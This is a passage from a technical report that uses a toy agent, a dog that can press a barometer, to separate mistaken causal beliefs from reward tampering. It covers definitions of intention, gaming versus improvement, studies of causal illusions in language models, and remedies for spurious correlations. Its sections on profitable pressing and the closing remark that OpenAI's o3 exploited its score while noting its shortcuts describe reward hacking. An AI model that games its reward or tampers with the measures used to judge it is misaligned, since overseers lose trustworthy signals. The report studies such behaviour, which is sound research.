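| Nothing | Presses at low readings whatever it wants |

More data wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the watcher knows the policy perfectly. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but they argue that this doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Every pair that fits has to contain the information in the policy, and the last row of the table contains little else, so it is among the simplest. The third row is about as simple as the second, because it only adds two minus signs. (These claims are partly informal, as they depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.)

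They conclude that the watcher needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which it can't derive from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

The dog's case is easier because we know much more about it. Ashton wrote the reward function and chose the learning algorithm, so we can assume that the dog is trying, with some competence, to increase a reward. We then need to ask only whether it presses because of a false belief or because the reading itself raises its reward. The tests that follow depend on this assumption, and we could learn nothing from them about a dog that pressed whatever it wanted.

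### Changing the house

Two finished dogs with the same policy will react alike to anything they can see. A test therefore has to let the dog keep learning after the change, with the same source of reward as before, or else measure something other than its choices. These are the predictions for random pressure, except in the last row (all figures in this part are own arithmetic from Ashton's parameters):

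| Test | Mistaken pressing | Tampering | Intended strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the dog the pressure | Pressing loses its apparent advantage | Still presses when the reading is low | Waits for high pressure instead of a high reading |
| Mark pressed readings as pressed | Stops pressing and learns to wait | Still presses | Still waits |
| Disable the button, with no further learning | Still presses, but its mean reward rises from 2.06 to 4.12 | Still presses, but its mean reward falls from 7.50 to 7.00 | Still waits, with a mean reward of 4.12 |
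| Make the barometer perfectly accurate | May press more or less | Presses as before | Still waits, and its mean reward rises to 5.40 |
| Watch what it does after pressing | Dresses for sun | Dresses for the likely weather, if it cares about the weather too | Doesn't press |

Ashton's runs with visible pressure are an instance of the first test, except that Ashton trained new dogs instead of retraining the old ones. The runs with persistent pressure give clearer evidence than those with random pressure. With persistent pressure, pressing at low pressure is worth 2.52 and leaving in a coat is worth 2.80, and no dog learned to press. With random pressure, a dog that can see the pressure has no use for the barometer, so pressing is exactly as good as waiting. Pressing would not be a mistake in that case, so the fact that no dog learned to do it is weaker evidence.

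This test also requires measuring the hidden state, which is often impossible. A dog that stops pressing when it can see the pressure may not have learned anything about the button, and might start again if we hid the pressure.

Marking the pressed readings deals with the dog's mistake more directly, because it separates the two situations that the value table had merged. But only the dog should see the mark. If the owner saw it too and withheld the reward, a tampering dog would also stop pressing, and we would take it for a mistaken one. Conversely, a learner that had only the records from the house with the radio would keep its false belief despite the mark, and we would take it for a tampering dog.

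Disabling the button doesn't immediately change what the pressing dogs do, but it changes their rewards in opposite directions. Pressing a disabled button amounts to waiting for a high reading, so the mistaken dog's reward doubles, while the tampering dog loses a reliable source of reward. The test follows directly from the definitions of mistaken and profitable pressing, but the tester needs to know the agent's reward. That is straightforward for Ashton's dogs but not for a person, or for a language model that receives no reward after training.

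Making the barometer more accurate is a poor test of mistaken pressing. An untouched high reading becomes better evidence of sun, which raises the apparent value of pressing, but a low reading also becomes better evidence of rain, which raises the value of the coat. With a perfect barometer, the coat is worth 2.80. Pressing looks worth 5.08 if the dog's records contain no walks after a press, and 2.65 if the pressed share is 0.4, so the dog would press in the first case but not the second.

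Making the barometer's untouched readings high or low at random would work better. The mistaken dog would learn that the readings had nothing to do with sun, and stop pressing. The tampering dog would keep pressing, because its owner would still reward high readings. This wouldn't distinguish a mistaken dog from one with the intended strategy, though, because both would ignore the barometer and leave at once without a coat.

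The dog's behaviour after pressing can show why it pressed only if it then faces a choice that depends on the hidden state. Suppose that pressure persists, that the dog can tell when it has just pressed, and that the owner adds a large biscuit for a high reading to the usual rewards for the weather. After pressing at a low reading, the dog has a 34% chance of sun. Not counting the biscuit, leaving with a coat is then worth −0.08 and leaving without one is worth −2.56. A dog that pressed for the biscuit and understood the button would put on its coat, while a dog that thought it had brought out the sun would not. Similarly, a schoolchild who warms a thermometer on a lamp and then plays football outside doesn't believe that he has a fever. The test fails if pressure is random, because sun and rain are then equally likely after a press and even a well-informed dog does better without a coat.

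### What the dog intends

The pressing dogs seem to differ in intention, and we can apply formal definitions of intention to them. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent by its beliefs about causes and its utilities. They count an action as intended if the agent had an alternative and expected no other action to be better. The mistaken dog's press meets this definition, because pressing has the highest value in its table.

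Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test which outcomes an agent intended by asking whether it would still have had a reason to act if those outcomes were already settled. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. In its simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good as the one it chose. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

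The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition. The expectations use the agent's own beliefs. (The definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice mattered.)

For the dog, let π be pressing at a low reading and then leaving without a coat, and let π̂ be waiting for one period and then leaving without a coat. The two cost the same. Each dog would value them as follows, at a pressed share of 0.4 for the mistaken dog (own arithmetic):

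| Policy | Mistaken dog | Tampering dog |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1.92 | 6.60 |
| Wait | −1.97 | −1.00 |
| Wait, with the reading fixed as if it had pressed | 1.92 | 6.60 |
| Wait, with the weather fixed as it expects after a press | 1.92 | −1.00 |

Both dogs intend a high reading, because if one were guaranteed, waiting would be as good as pressing. Only the mistaken dog also intends sun, which is the distinction we wanted. It can intend sun even though pressing has no effect on the weather. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world, which can be wrong.

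The definitions differ on what it means to intend a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require it to be the best outcome the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this can include outcomes the agent can't influence. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns a reward whenever a user watches, and the best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the outcome is uncertain. A dog that puts its chance of sun at 69% might be a borderline case.

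These definitions all depend on what the agent believes, which we usually can't inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, where we fix an outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. When experimenters put the coin in front of one such agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

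Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and belief-based definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes policy only for a strictly higher reward. A dog that wrongly believes its press changes the weather does not meet this condition. In the real house, fixing the weather as it would have been after a press changes nothing, because the press never affected the weather. The dog therefore has no reason to change its policy, so the behavioural definition wrongly implies that it didn't intend to bring about sun.

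A cruder intervention, closer to the CoinRun test, would show what each dog wants, but not what it believes about the button. If we made every day sunny and let the dogs keep learning, the mistaken dog would find that it could leave at once without a coat for a reward of 8, and it would stop pressing, while the tampering dog would continue.

Ward and colleagues met a similar ambiguity with the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended its first answer to get them help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies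 that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with an explosive until the user named it, or that the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The changed answer fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the cause was GPT-4's beliefs or its goals.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention, and would judge it by the probabilities an agent ought to have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. After pressing, the mistaken dog believes it has a 31% chance of getting wet without a coat, when the true figure is 50%. Leaving in its coat would have reduced the chance to zero. Ignoring differences in cost, its degree of blame for the soaking is 0.31 by its own beliefs and 0.50 by accurate ones.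 The definition leaves open whether a dog that can't remember pressing ought to have known the true probability.

### Gaming and improvement

We can't tell from an agent's intention whether its action did any good. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) offer a way to measure this in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They study people who change their behaviour because they will be judged by a decision rule. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing improves applicants' skills, the rule gives them a reason to become better engineers, but if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions improve the application without improving the applicant's skills.

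Let Y be the quality that the decision-maker cares about. The improvement that a rule produces is

I = (average Y after people respond to the rule) − (average Y before)

Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivizes improvement if I is positive and gaming otherwise. If Y is the weather on a given day, pressing leaves it unchanged, so I is zero and pressing counts as gaming. This is true of both dogs, since I depends on what happens to Y and not on what anyone believes. To classify a press, we need to know the agent's intention as well as the effect on the outcome. A press is mistaken if it leaves the outcome unchanged and the agent intended to change it. It is tampering if the agent wanted only the reading and the reading is rewarded.

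Miller and colleagues show that rewarding an indicator does not always produce gaming, because the result also depends on how much effort each response takes. In their example, X causes Y and Y causes the indicator Z. The rule rewards only Z, but people may find it easier to raise X and Z together than to raise Z alone. With one set of effort levels that satisfies their conditions, a person raises Z by 1 and X by 0.5, and so raises Y by 0.5 (own arithmetic from their formula). An owner who pays for a high reading on the room thermometer will likewise get a warm room if lighting the stove is easier than reaching the thermometer.

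A designer therefore has to know the causes as well as the costs. Miller and colleagues prove that finding a rule that incentivizes improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal structure of the variables. They also point out that calling behavior "gaming" usually reflects the decision-maker's point of view, and that people may have legitimate reasons to resist a rule.

### Four hard cases

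Suppose the barometer's needle sticks and a tap frees it. The tap lets the pressure determine where the needle stops, whereas the dog's button prevents this. Tapping therefore improves the dog's information, although it looks like pressing because it changes the reading but not the pressure. Under a literal reading of Miller and colleagues' definition, it counts as gaming because the weather doesn't improve. With the needle stuck at low, the dog can't average more than 0, whereas a tap that carries a penalty of 1 and restores the barometer is worth 2.73 (my own arithmetic, as in the next example).

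Even a genuine repair can become a form of pressing if the agent makes it selectively. Suppose a barometer's needle is stuck half the time, at a random reading, and a tap immediately gives a normal reading. If an agent taps every time, its high readings are correct 90% of the time. If it taps only when the reading is low, it keeps every false high reading, and its high readings are correct only 74% of the time. This biases the readings even though the agent never fakes one. We could detect this by checking whether the agent ever taps a barometer that reads high.

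A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, which may still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Whether taking one counts as pressing depends on what we are trying to change. If the hidden state is an infection and the patient's reported pain is the indicator, a placebo that eases the pain without affecting the infection has only moved the indicator. If the aim is to relieve the pain, the same pill has succeeded, and the patient is right that it helps but wrong about how. Placebos also complicate the test of marking pressed readings, because telling patients that the pill is a placebo could change how they feel as well as what they know.

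A fever can be both a sign of illness and a cause of harm. Suppose an infection keeps people ill for ten days, and the high fever it causes adds two more. People with the fever are then ill for twelve days, but bringing it down saves them only two. Treating the fever improves the outcome, so it isn't pressing in the full sense, but expecting it to save all twelve days is a mistake. The spurious belief here is a matter of degree, and we can measure it as the difference between the expected and the actual effect, which is ten days. Treatment also has a less obvious drawback, because a normal temperature no longer shows that the infection has gone.

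The published confidence index is the hardest case for the definitions. In this example, an office surveys households about the economy every month and publishes a score. Shops and employers read it, and order more goods and hire more people when it is high. An official who inflates the score doesn't change what the households said, but may well bring about the growth that a genuine high score would have predicted. Because the published score affects growth, the official's belief that it does isn't spurious. If growth follows, Miller and colleagues' measure is positive and the inflated score counts as an improvement.

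It is still a deception, which neither definition was designed to detect, and it works only while readers trust the index. As more high scores are false, a high score becomes weaker evidence of confidence, and sensible readers respond to it less. An official who estimated the effect when scores were honest would gradually become mistaken about it. We therefore have to ask whether setting the index changes the outcome, as we did for the barometer, and also how long the effect will last once people know that somebody is setting it.

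### Do language models mistake coincidence for cause?

In the house with random pressure, sun follows half of the dog's presses and half of the periods without a press. Psychologists call this a null contingency, meaning the outcome is equally likely with or without its supposed cause. They have long used null contingencies to study illusions of causality in people, and researchers have recently given similar tasks to language models.

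Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios. Each listed between 20 and 100 patients, and stated whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. The recovery rate was always the same with and without the treatment. A model playing the part of a doctor or medical researcher then rated the treatment's effectiveness, with 0 meaning not effective, 50 quite effective and 100 totally effective. They put each scenario to each model ten times:

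| Model | Mean rating | Share of zero answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.07 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge doesn't explain the result. Some of the treatments were real drugs such as paracetamol, for which a model might reasonably have relied on what it already knew, but the ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases, and if anything slightly higher.

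The correct answer is less clearly zero than the study's design implies. If ten patients took the drug, ten did not, and four in each group recovered, the 95% interval for the difference in recovery rates is about ±43 percentage points (own arithmetic). A cautious doctor might not rule out a benefit, although that wouldn't justify a rating of 75. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid the ends of a scale, and that they had no human results for a fair comparison. They didn't include any treatments that worked, so we can't tell whether the models would have rated those higher. They take the results as support for the view that models repeat causal language without understanding it, but this design can't establish that. All three models date from 2024.

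Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and recruited 100 people for each of three tasks. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of a large community (18 favourable) and 13 about members of a smaller one (9 favourable). The proportion of favourable statements was the same for both communities, but most of the models chose a teammate from the smaller one significantly less than half the time. People chose the smaller community more than 40% of the time, which was not significantly below half at the 1% level. A similar task about investing in companies gave similar results, except for two of the smaller models.

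A preference for the larger group can be reasonable, though Mai and colleagues interpret it as seeing a relationship that isn't there. Someone who started with a uniform prior over how often people behave well, and updated by Bayes' rule, would estimate 67.9% for the large community and 66.7% for the small one (own arithmetic). The difference is tiny, but an agent that always picks the option with the higher estimate would choose the large community every time, so choosing it half the time is not the only rational answer.

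Mai and colleagues' remaining task is closer to the dog's mistake. Participants rated the connection between ambiguous events on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. Mai and colleagues report that the models were more inclined than people to see causal stories in these events. This is better evidence of causal illusion, though it rests on only two scenarios.

Other results are more favourable to the models. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgements about an effect with two independent causes. The dog's barometer has this structure, because pressure and the button can both produce a high reading. Learning that somebody pressed the button should make high pressure less likely than it seemed from the reading alone, an inference called explaining away. Ashton's DQN dogs couldn't make this inference.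 Most of the models made it strongly, while people made it only weakly. Most models also correctly treated the two causes as independent, while people often didn't.

The two results are compatible. Dettki and colleagues told their models which variables caused which, while Carro and colleagues gave theirs a list of cases to judge from. A model may reason well with a causal graph it is given and still be poor at working out the graph from data. But the studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

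A model that can run its own experiments can correct its errors if it chooses those experiments well. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested whether models could discover which objects activate a machine. Models less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cases that agree with what one already believes, found the rule more often. This is a correlation across models, so it may partly reflect general ability. In the dog's house, an agent with this bias would keep pressing to see whether sun followed, without checking how often the sun came out when it didn't press.

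In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated causal systems at random so that a model couldn't rely on what it had read about real ones. Because an agent can solve a problem without recovering the causal structure, they scored the two separately. Agents recovered the structure more accurately when they combined observations with experiments, and even strong agents struggled when they could only experiment. A major weakness was stopping too early.

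Two further benchmarks are designed to test the difference between seeing a value and setting it. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same problems with and without a limited budget of experiments. *CausalGame* (2026) comes closest to the dog's problem, placing agents in games with hidden confounders and faulty measurements, where mistaking a correlation for a cause leads to a worse outcome. But a poor score could also come from bad planning, so it would need follow-up tests like those described above.

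A text version of the dog's house could provide examples of mistaken pressing and of pressing done only to change the reading. The barometer would need an unfamiliar name, because barometers appear often in language models' training data. Each model would also need some trial presses, say 50, to see that they didn't make sun more likely. Some models would then be rewarded for the weather and others for the reading. A model that had seen the results of its trial presses and still pressed to change the weather would be making the dog's mistake, but a model that pressed only when it was rewarded for the reading would not.

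## Remedies and what each assumes

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop agents from learning spurious correlations. Each corrects a particular error, and a remedy that helps one agent can be useless or harmful for another. The figures for the dog below were calculated for this report from Ashton's parameters, with random pressure and a discount factor of 0.95 unless stated otherwise.

### Remembering the last action

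The simplest remedy for Ashton's dogs is one bit of memory that records whether the dog has just pressed the button. Readings that follow a press then have their own row in the value table, so pressing no longer looks better than the coat.

This assumes that the dog pressed the button. If a child pressed it, the bit would be wrong and the dog would trust the reading.

A longer memory can also help an agent infer the hidden state. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment with a 12-step game. A hidden condition, fixed for the whole game, determines the best choice. At each step the agent gets a hint about the condition, and the hint is wrong 35% of the time. An agent without memory scored 86.7, and one using a recurrent network to infer the condition scored 99.4. When the hints were wrong 45% of the time, the scores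 were 60.1 and 99.7.

The survey reports that the network identified the condition correctly every time. The hints can't fully explain this, because a majority vote over 12 of them would be right about 85% of the time in the first version and 63% in the second (own arithmetic). The network also saw the rewards, which presumably revealed the condition. The dog can't use this method, because the only reward that depends on the pressure arrives on the walk, after the problem is over. When the pressure is random, its earlier readings don't help either.

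### Comparing two estimates of the same value

A designer who overlooked the button wouldn't know what the dog needed to remember. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) offers a warning signal that requires only the agent's own experience. The signal builds on the comparison between one-step values and full returns described earlier.

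Their method uses TD(λ), which estimates values from a weighted average of returns of different lengths. At λ = 0 it is the one-step backup, and at λ = 1 it uses the full return. The λ-discrepancy of a policy π is

Λ = ‖Q_π^λ₁ − Q_π^λ₂‖

which is the size of the difference between two tables of action values for the same policy, estimated with different values of λ. Allen and colleagues suggest measuring it as a root mean square, weighted by how often the agent takes each action on each observation.

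If the observations contain everything relevant, the two tables agree for every policy. By the main theorem, if they disagree for even one policy, they disagree for all policies except a set of measure zero, so a policy chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

If a dog presses at every low reading and leaves without a coat at every high one, half of its exits follow a press. The one-step backup therefore gives pressing a value of 1.43, while the full returns average −1. The two tables of values match for everything else this dog does, so the whole gap of 2.43 is in the entry for pressing. The root mean square discrepancy is 1.40.

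Hidden pressure alone does not cause a discrepancy. When pressure is random, it is high for nine out of ten untouched high readings, regardless of what happened before. Allen and colleagues show that if hidden states always occur in fixed proportions like this, the problem is equivalent to a fully observable one. Pressing the indicator changes the proportions, so here the discrepancy detects exactly the dog's mistake.

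Measuring the discrepancy from experience requires some presses. A dog that waits for a high reading and never presses would show no discrepancy, but if it pressed at 1% of low readings, the measured discrepancy would be about 0.34.

The theorem does not cover some problems where the agent needs memory, because their discrepancy is zero for every policy. In Parity Check, for example, an agent sees two colours, one after the other, and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Every observation has an expected return of zero, so the two tables agree. Adding a small random memory is usually enough to break the symmetry and reveal the need for memory.

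Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy for training. They gave a recurrent agent two value networks with different values of λ and penalized differences between their estimates, which trains the agent's memory to keep information that makes the estimates agree. Over 30 runs, this agent did better than an ordinary recurrent agent in all four large test problems, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man. On small textbook problems both agents were close to optimal, so the penalty might add little in a problem as small as the dog's. The theory applies only to values that have settled, although the penalty also helped during training.

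The comparison would miss the error in the house with the radio. The people there pressed mostly when they knew the pressure was high, so the weather after their presses really was good. One-step values and full returns would therefore give the same inflated figure.

### Rewarding the agent for disproving its model

An agent can also look for evidence against its own causal graph. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) test this in KeyChest, a grid world where the agent eats food to restore its health and collects keys to open chests. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it reaches the food. The food signal is noisy, so "food and a key" predicts an increase in health better than food alone does. The fitted graph then has an arrow from keys to health, although keys don't affect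 health.

They correct this by giving the agent a temporary reward for behaviour that could expose the error. They tried three versions:

- To test an arrow from one variable to another, they reward a high value of the first together with a low value of the second.
- To test a single variable, they reward the agent for setting it to a chosen value while changing little else.
- To test the whole graph, they reward the agent for reaching situations that the graph predicts badly.

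In KeyChest, the informative experiment is to use up the key on a chest and then eat. Agents that acted at random or pursued the ordinary reward very rarely produced the data needed to find the correct graph in the two layouts. The method found that graph more often with the intervention rewards. Rewarding bad predictions worked best in the layout used to compare all three versions, because it didn't require choosing the right arrow or variable to test.

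For the dog, the suspect causal arrow runs from the reading to the sun. If we rewarded high readings followed by rain, the dog would learn to press before its walks, since rain follows half of pressed high readings but only 18% of untouched ones. In 25 such walks, we would expect about 20 sunny ones if the reading caused the weather and about 12 if it didn't, a gap of roughly three standard errors. Each trial earns −1 instead of the 2.73 from waiting, so the dog would lose about 93 units of reward, a small loss over the thousands of walks ahead of it.

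However, even the right data won't remove the false arrow from the reading to the weather if the dog's model has no variable for the press. Suppose the model includes only the reading and the weather. Once half of the recorded high readings come from presses, sun still follows 66% of high readings and 18% of low ones, so the arrow gets weaker but doesn't disappear. Volodin and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, in which two states look alike and the best-fitting graph depends on the policy that collected the data. Their KeyChest environment avoids the problem because the variables they designed by hand already include eating food, the true cause of better health.

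### Keeping the network's attention on a useful input

Some agents have the information they need and learn to ignore it because it never matters on their usual path (policy confounding, described earlier). *Breaking Habits*, by Suau, finds that a common part of training reduces this problem. Many on-policy algorithms, including A2C, adjust the policy according to an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value the policy gets from that state. If the network uses only part of the state, written Φ(s), then

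A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is how often this particular state and action underlie what the network uses, and Q̃ is the average value of the other possible state-action pairs. The first factor is close to 1 for rare pairs and close to 0 for common ones, so rare pairs have more influence on training.

Suppose we give the dog a record of its last action, but the network is starting to ignore it because only 1% of high readings follow a press. The dog leaves without a coat whenever the reading is high. Leaving this way is worth 5.12 if the reading is untouched and 0 if it follows a press. If training used these raw values, the exits after a press would have no effect. The advantages are 0.05 for an untouched reading and −5.07 for a pressed one, so training on them gives a single bad exit about a hundred times the weight of a good one.

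Suau trained two on-policy algorithms in three small grid worlds, ten times each. Agents trained on advantages coped when they had to leave their usual path, whereas agents trained on raw values did poorly. This seems to conflict with earlier experiments in the same worlds, where PPO failed despite using advantages. Suau argues that PPO failed because most versions of it rescale the advantages in each batch, which cancels the extra weight on rare cases. Tests with and without the rescaling supported this explanation.

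The remedy assumes that the rare cases still occur and that full returns contribute to the estimate of Q. It could help an A2C dog keep using its record of presses, but only while the dog still pressed occasionally. It couldn't help Ashton's original dogs, because their networks had no such record. Suau cautions that the worlds are deliberately simple and that using advantages doesn't guarantee a causal representation.

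### Assuming the worst about borrowed data

When the records come from somebody who saw more than the learner, the effect of an action may be impossible to calculate, but we can still put a lower limit on it. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such a limit into DQN. In words, their rule is

value of x ≥ P(x) × (value after x in the records) + P(not x) × (worst possible value)

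where the probabilities depend on the observed state. The records show what happened when the demonstrator chose x. For the occasions when the demonstrator chose something else, the algorithm assumes that x would have led to the lowest possible reward and the worst next state.

Tests of the Causal-DQN algorithm used 12 Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, for instance, the learner couldn't see its opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the records than they were. Causal-DQN learned to aim for the corners. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, it averaged 1.04 across the games, while three versions of ordinary DQN scored between 0.09 and 0.13. It beat the demonstrator in seven of the 12 games.

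Two features of the test favour the method. Li and colleagues designed the games by hiding parts of the screen that the demonstrator used but didn't need, so good play was still possible. They also stopped training after a million steps, although a DQN that learned by playing the masked game usually started to improve after about three million. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from pessimism in general, because none of the three rivals was pessimistic about actions missing from the records.

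In the house with the radio, the same rule gives a surprising result. Suppose that the learner knows the rewards and takes the weather from the household's records, in which half of the days have a press:

| Choice | Value in the records | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, no coat | 3.84 | −2.08 | 0 |
| Don't press, coat | 0.88 | −3.56 | −2 |
| Don't press, no coat | −3.84 | −5.92 | 0 |

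These figures leave out any penalty for pressing. The guaranteed values are all correct lower limits, so the learner no longer overestimates the value of pressing. But pressing still has the highest guaranteed value, so the learner still presses. The household pressed about half the time, so the rule deducts the same amount from both choices and can't change which looks better. The learner would learn more from a few presses of its own.

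A different kind of pessimism protects against changes in the hidden condition. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because human activity affects both brightness and traffic. If the car learns to treat darkness as a sign of empty roads, a busy night could be dangerous. Their algorithm replaces one feature of a recorded situation with the value from an otherwise similar record. A learned causal model predicts what would follow, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered records.

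Ding and colleagues compared their algorithm with seven others on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. They scaled the scores so that a standard algorithm scored 1 under training conditions. When they changed the correlations, the standard algorithm's scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.81, while theirs scored between 0.61 and 1.04. They acknowledge that swapping features can also break genuine causal links, and performance got much worse when they altered more than 80% of the data.

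The theory assumes that the hidden condition doesn't affect the reward, except through what the agent observes. This is reasonable for the car, which can see the traffic and doesn't need to infer it from the brightness. But the dog's reward depends on the weather, which depends on the hidden pressure. Training the dog to disregard changes in the barometer would take away its best clue to the weather.

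### Hiding the barometer

The bluntest proposal is to hide any feature that doesn't cause the outcome. Another experiment in the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues tests this on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added eight signals to the usual four measurements. During training the extra signals indicated the best action, and in the test they were pure noise. One agent received all 12 inputs, and the other only the original four:

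| Version of the task | All inputs: training | All inputs: test | Four inputs: training | Four inputs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The second agent couldn't rely on the extra signals because it never received them. The result therefore shows the benefit of removing misleading inputs once somebody has identified them. The experimenters could identify the signals because they had created them. With the heavy pole, the agent without them scored much lower during training.

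Removing the barometer would deprive the dog of useful information, even though the barometer seems to qualify for removal because it correlates with the weather and doesn't cause it. Without it, the dog's best option is to leave at once without a coat, which is worth 0, compared with 3.48 for dressing by the reading. Even the mistaken dog does better than 0, averaging 2.06. Hiding the barometer would beat pressing it only when pressure persists (1.24 compared with 0.78), and even then the dog would do far better by using the barometer properly.

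An agent can rely on a correlation only if it will still hold when the agent uses it. The extra signals in CartPole stopped working in the test, whereas an untouched barometer stays 90% accurate. A third experiment in the survey is closer to the dog's case. The best medical dose, price or advertising bid depended on a hidden quantity, and a noisy signal of that quantity was available. Policies that used the signal earned about 65% more than policies without it, so the difference mostly measures how useful the information was, rather than the benefit of any causal correction.

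For the dog, we should disable the button and keep the barometer, which would double even the mistaken dog's reward, as shown earlier.

### What a robust agent must have learned

We could also train the agent under so many conditions that a false causal belief would lower its reward. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under enough interventions must have learned a causal model. If we know the agent's best policy under every mixture of a large class of interventions, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for the variables that influence its reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, we can recover an approximate model that becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink.

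We can infer which probability of sun the dog is using from when it starts taking a coat. Suppose we tell the dog that somebody has set the barometer to high, and that a machine will make it rain with probability q. The dog must leave at once, with or without a coat. If it believes that P(sun | do(reading high)) is p, it should take the coat when q exceeds 1 − 3/(7p). A dog that knows the true value of p is 0.5 takes the coat once the chance of artificial rain exceeds 14%. A dog that treats the pressed reading as genuine uses 0.82, and doesn't take the coat until the chance exceeds 48%.

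The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the other variables that determine the reward.
- No single choice is best under every intervention, because otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The result holds for almost all models, which excludes cases where the probabilities happen to cancel out.

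The dog's choice of clothing fits the first assumption, since wearing a coat doesn't change the weather. The dog's full problem fits less well, because pressing the indicator changes what the dog sees before its next decision. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), extends the approach to sequences of actions, but assumes that the agent can observe its environment fully.

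Success in one environment is much weaker evidence of causal knowledge. Ashton's A2C dogs found excellent policies without being tested under any interventions, so the theorem doesn't imply that they had learned how a barometer works. The theorem also doesn't provide a training method or show that an agent stores its causal model in a recognizable form, but it does imply that an agent can't adapt well to all these changes without learning what its actions cause.

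### Why understanding doesn't stop profitable pressing

That conclusion helps if the dog's reward depends on the weather, because a dog that knows its button doesn't affect the sun has no reason to press it. But if the owner rewards the dog according to the barometer, the dog can use the same knowledge to infer that pressing the button will earn a reward. It could infer this before ever touching the button, while a less capable dog might need many trials to discover it.

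Most of the remedies therefore fail when the reward follows the reading, and one makes matters worse:

| Remedy | Reward follows the weather | Reward follows the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the last action | Stops pressing | Still presses |
| λ-discrepancy for pressing | 2.43, a clear warning | 0, no warning |
| Hidden barometer | Leaves at once, average reward 0 | Presses every time, average reward 7.00 |
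| Correct causal model | Waits, average reward 4.12 | Presses when the reading is low, average reward 7.50 |

The discrepancy disappears because the one-step value of pressing is now correct. Hiding the barometer makes the dog press more, because it can no longer tell when the reading is already high and presses to make sure. Rewarding the dog for experiments would only help it find the button sooner. OpenAI's o3 described its shortcuts accurately in its notes, which shows that an agent can understand what it is doing and still exploit its score.

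If the dog presses the button because pressing earns it more reward, the reward has to change. The owner could base the reward on what they see out of the window, or withhold it when the dog has set the reading. A partial change can be enough for a dog that understands the button, since it presses only if more than about three quarters of its reward depends on the reading (as calculated earlier).

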